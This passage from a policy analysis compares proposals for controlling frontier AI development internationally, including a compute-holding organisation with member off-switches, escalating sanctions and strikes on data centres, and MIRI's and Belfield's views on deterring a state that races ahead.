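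The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy proposes an international organisation to formalise this standoff. The organisation would hold most frontier computers, develop AI and monitor how states used it. Its executive could act quickly, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries created in the early 1950s to manage industries they had recently used to fight one another. As the situation stabilised, the organisation would return some of the computers to national control for approved uses.

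The organisation could punish a state that misused AI by cutting off its access first to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models, and finally to most of its computing power. Harsher penalties would need votes from more members. Losing access would be a serious threat to a state that used the organisation's computers from abroad but, like expulsion from a CERN for AI, it would mean little to a host that had already seized the computers.

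For that case, the member states would have their own off-switches, which a minority could trigger together. The strategy suggests a threshold of about 30% of members, though it allows for a much higher one, possibly above half. At 30%, three members of a nine-state project could stop it, so the host couldn't protect a dangerous run by winning over most of the others. In a worldwide organisation with 100 members, 30 would have to act, which might be difficult in the few days after a seizure. A large minority could also vote for a general pause against the organisation's wishes. The members would still need a rule for ending that pause.

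If the host disabled the off-switches, individual states could attack the data centres, which the organisation would build far from cities to limit casualties. This would let states stop the work even if the organisation had been captured, but in practice only a few military powers could attack a site in the US, and most of those would fear the American response.

### Stopping a state that is already ahead

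Critics of outside enforcement can object that it would either start a war or fail. The precedents MIRI's researchers cite do little to answer this. They include the cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and both faced much stronger opponents. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and sanctions haven't made it give up its arsenal. MIRI's researchers say that precedents show only that governments can adopt such measures, not that the measures will succeed.

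MIRI's main reply is that governments would seldom need force if they understood the danger. A leader who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, including their own citizens, would have little reason to build it. Stating the consequences openly should also deter the few who were tempted. This is persuasive if all the major governments share MIRI's view of the risk. But a US president who thought the danger was exaggerated would probably see a Chinese attack on an American data centre as an attempt to destroy the US lead, and respond accordingly.

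The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy replies that escalation would be gradual. States would begin with measures such as trade restrictions and use missiles only if everything else had failed, so the host would have many chances to back down. The paper also points out that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. This is weak evidence about a strike on the US, because Russia and Ukraine were already at war and Ukraine's strikes didn't threaten to deprive Russia of the most powerful technology in the world. The strategy would keep the thresholds for intervention deliberately vague, which lets governments avoid automatic escalation but makes it easier for a host to cross a threshold by mistake. The paper leaves open whether the approach would do more good than harm.

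The strategy estimates that a host already ahead would need more than three to five years after AGI to gain a decisive military advantage, because defending a nuclear deterrent is much easier than defeating one. Other states would have that long to respond. They would also have some warning, since leading AI companies employ people from many countries who would notice AI taking over the research. If that estimate is right, a state with nuclear weapons could still bargain with the host for several years. But nuclear weapons are much better for deterring an invasion than for stopping a training run, and the run might be over before the threat became credible.

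The warning might also fail. After signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union secretly employed about 40,000 people on biological weapons, and Western intelligence learned the programme's full scale only from defectors. An AI project that needed very few human researchers would be easier to hide. The strategy's author accepts that advanced AI would make secret work harder to detect, and relies on gathering the computers in monitored sites before that happens. If states don't manage this before AI can do much of AI research, the author would next prefer a project led by the US and other democracies that pauses at about that point. This project would resemble Belfield's partnership, and the US would probably decide whether to pause.

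Belfield gives a better reason to expect that a joint project would give rivals some warning. Its members would have to share some information with each other about when a large run would start, how long it would last and how much computation it would use. They could pass some of this to rivals, along with edited risk assessments, without revealing how to build the model. An American president would also find it hard to prepare a surprise attack with the AI while allied officials and companies were involved. The US could end this transparency by expelling its partners, but rivals would notice the expulsion and could treat it as a warning.
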